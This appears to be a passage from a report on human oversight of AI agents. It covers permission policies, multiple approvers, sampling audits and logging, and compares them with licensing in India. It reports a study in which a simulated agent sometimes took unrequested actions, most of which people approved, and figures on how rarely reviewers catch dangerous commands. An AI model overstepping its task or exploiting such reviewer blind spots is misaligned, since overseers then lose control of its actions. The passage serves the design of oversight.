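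People may also avoid committing to criteria. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced interruptions but left most of the difficult decisions for later. This group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action separately. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

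Adding approvers helps only if each one makes a separate check. In India, consulting up to ten authorities on each application added to the delays. If each reviewer has a 13.6 percent chance of catching a dangerous command, as in Anthropic's test, two who work independently have a 25 percent chance of catching it between them. They would do worse if each assumed that the other had looked carefully. Two approvals also take twice as much reviewing time, so reviewers may rush their checks unless the organization hires more people. The EU's demand for separate verification addresses reviewers' reliance on each other but not the extra workload.

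Auditing lets work go ahead and checks some of it afterward. India mostly neglected it. Hazari noted deficiencies in the follow-up after officials granted licenses, and the committee meant to review licensing decisions did not meet for almost two years. The 2025 panel proposed inspections by accredited private firms, with a computer choosing whom to inspect partly at random and partly by risk. Policy Circle's *Ease of doing business needs state-level reform* warned that this would weaken enforcement unless the law made clear who was liable when an inspector missed something.

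An audit of agents' actions needs a record of them, and only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did. With complete logs, an organization could estimate how much harm its reviewers miss, which the Indian inquiries into license fraud could not do. If auditors checked 200 of 10,000 approved actions at random and found four harmful ones, they would estimate about 200 harmful actions in total. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. But an audit comes too late to recover a leaked password or a deleted database that had no backup, so it can replace prior approval only for actions that someone can undo.
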